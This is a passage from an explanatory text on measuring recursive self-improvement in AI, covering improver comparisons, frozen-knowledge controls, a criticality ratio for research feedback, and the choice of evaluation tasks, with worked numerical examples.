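The choice of k can also determine which improver scores higher. If one improver gains 8 points in its first ten attempts and then levels off at 10 points, while another gains 3 points in ten attempts and 20 in fifty, the first is ahead at k = 10 and the second is ahead at k = 50.

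### When a better improver counts as recursive

*From Grind to Grasp* sets two conditions for what it calls positive recursive gain. First, the old system must have helped produce the new one. A tester can check this by altering part of the old system and seeing whether the production of the new one changes. Second, the new system must make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and the same outside information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains along a whole sequence of systems, with the same evaluator and the same rule for counting work throughout.

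The criterion measures each improvement relative to the system that made it, not against a fixed level of performance. If the target were a fixed score of 65, B would need less work than A simply because it starts at 60 rather than 50. From their own starting points, A gained 10 tasks in twenty attempts and B gained 2.

In the last column of the table, B is a better improver than A because it raises P by 15 tasks, while A raises it by 10. The recursive gain is still not positive, because B's next step is harder than A's was. Applying both versions to the shared program P tests their skill as improvers. An intelligence explosion depends on whether the next improvement has become easier, which is tested by comparing the gains each version makes when it starts from itself.

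If A needs 1,000 steps to make an improvement of a given size, and each successor in a chain needs at least one step fewer, the chain can contain at most 999 such reductions. After that, the successors have to make larger improvements with the same work or get more outside information. For programs that act partly at random, *From Grind to Grasp* compares the budgets at which each system succeeds with a stated probability, such as 80%.

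*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of self-improving robots, distinguishes levels of improvement. If a robot arm keeps missing a grasp, adding a corrected grasp to its training data improves the robot, while changing the rule that selects which failed grasps to correct improves the learning procedure. The person or system that changes that rule is the improver, and only changes to the improver can make the process recursive.

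The survey compares learning procedures by using each to train the same starting robot with the same resources. For recursion it adds two requirements. Let $I^{K}$ be an improver with knowledge K from earlier repairs, $K_0$ its knowledge at the start and $K_1$ its knowledge later. Let F be a set of new failures, and let J be the success of a robot trained by the procedure that the improver devises for them. The requirement named R1 is

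$$J\big(I^{K_1}(F)\big) > J\big(I^{K_0}(F)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the frozen-knowledge control, the same improver without what it has learned from its repairs.

Requirement R2 tests the improver's revision of itself. The tester has the improver $I^{K_1}$ make two revisions of itself from the same records, one with its acquired knowledge and one without it. The revision made with the knowledge must beat both the other revision and the unrevised improver. Suppose the unrevised improver leads to robots that succeed 60% of the time, the revision made without the knowledge to 66%, and the revision made with it to 65%. The improver has improved itself by 5 points but fails R2, because it would have done better without the knowledge. The gain came from abilities it already had, such as those of its language model.

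Withholding knowledge is easy when it is stored in notes or code, but the survey has no general method for withholding knowledge stored in a model's weights. It finds that no study of physical robots has yet isolated a gain due to recursion. Among the software systems, the transfer test for hyperagents comes close to R1, since it compares a developed improver with the original on a new task. The control that kept the original meta agent throughout shows that revising the improver helped, but not which of the things it had learned were responsible.

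### Rapid gains on one task and a steady overall pace

Companies that use their AI models to develop the next ones face the same question on a larger scale, and their evidence can seem contradictory. For example, a laboratory might test each new model by having it speed up the same program. An old model might make the program run 2 times as fast and a new one 40 times as fast, while the laboratory finds that its development of new models has hardly sped up over the same period.

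Both findings can be correct. The factor of 40 applies to the code the model produced on one task. If speeding up code takes a tenth of the time needed to develop a new model, even a tool that did it instantly would make development only about 11% faster, because the other nine tenths would remain. Faster code might also let the laboratory run more experiments, but people may still have to choose, check and interpret them.

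Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the remaining influences into one number,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi\,a}{\sigma}.$$

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If a gain could raise research productivity by about 30%, half of that increase survives, and further progress becomes about 20% harder, then $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is (0.30 × 0.5)/0.20, or 0.75. The effect of any extra gain fades from one development cycle to the next when $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ is below 1, as it is here, and grows when it is above 1.

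More computing or more researchers can speed up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$, and a system with $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ above 1 may at first amplify its gains too slowly for anyone to notice. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A steep rise on a fixed task would show only that the models had become better at that task, and a steady overall pace would not prove that $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ was below 1. To estimate $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$, a laboratory would have to measure over several development cycles how much each gain helped the next cycle and how much harder the work had become.

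Even then, a laboratory that studied only itself could miss the effect of improvements it exchanges with others. Suppose two laboratories each have a value of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each also gets 0.5 from the other's, through published results and shared software. The value for the pair is 1.1, so together they amplify improvements that neither would amplify alone.

The result also depends on which resource the tester counts. Suppose a new system cuts the human work for the next improvement from 100 hours to 40 but triples the computing. If human work is the bottleneck, progress speeds up even though the improvement takes more computing. *From Grind to Grasp* therefore counts human work and computing separately. It cites GitHub's figure of 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. This shows how much more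 code people and machines are producing, but not whether a comparable advance now takes less work.

### The choice of tasks remains

All of these definitions measure an improver through the programs it makes, and somebody has to say what those programs should be good at.

| Measure | What it scores | What people must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Expected steps to a target | The target program |
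| Zelikman and colleagues | Average result of the solutions it improves | The tasks and starting solutions |
| *Huxley-Gödel Machine* | Scores of an agent's descendants | The benchmark |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gain after k new agents | The task, the starting agent and k |
| *From Grind to Grasp* | Work needed for a comparable gain | The evaluator and the rule for counting work |
| *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* | Success of the robots it trains | The test of success and the new failures |
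| Burtsev | Fall in the cost of research tasks | The set of tasks and their weights |

In the running example, suppose A and B each rewrite the same starting program, and each rewrite solves the same shares of X and Y as the version that wrote it. B is then the better improver if repairs and new programs count equally, but A is better if repairs make up 80% of the tasks.

A tester who scored the successors by universal intelligence would not need a list of tasks, but would have to choose a reference machine. Counting work involves a similar choice. *From Grind to Grasp* allows one fixed program to run every changing improvement procedure as code. This adds a limited amount of work, but it can be enough to change which procedure looks more efficient.

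A tester has to choose tasks even when the only thing a program has to improve is its own code. Code is better or worse only at some task, so the tester has to run the new version on one to find out whether it has improved.
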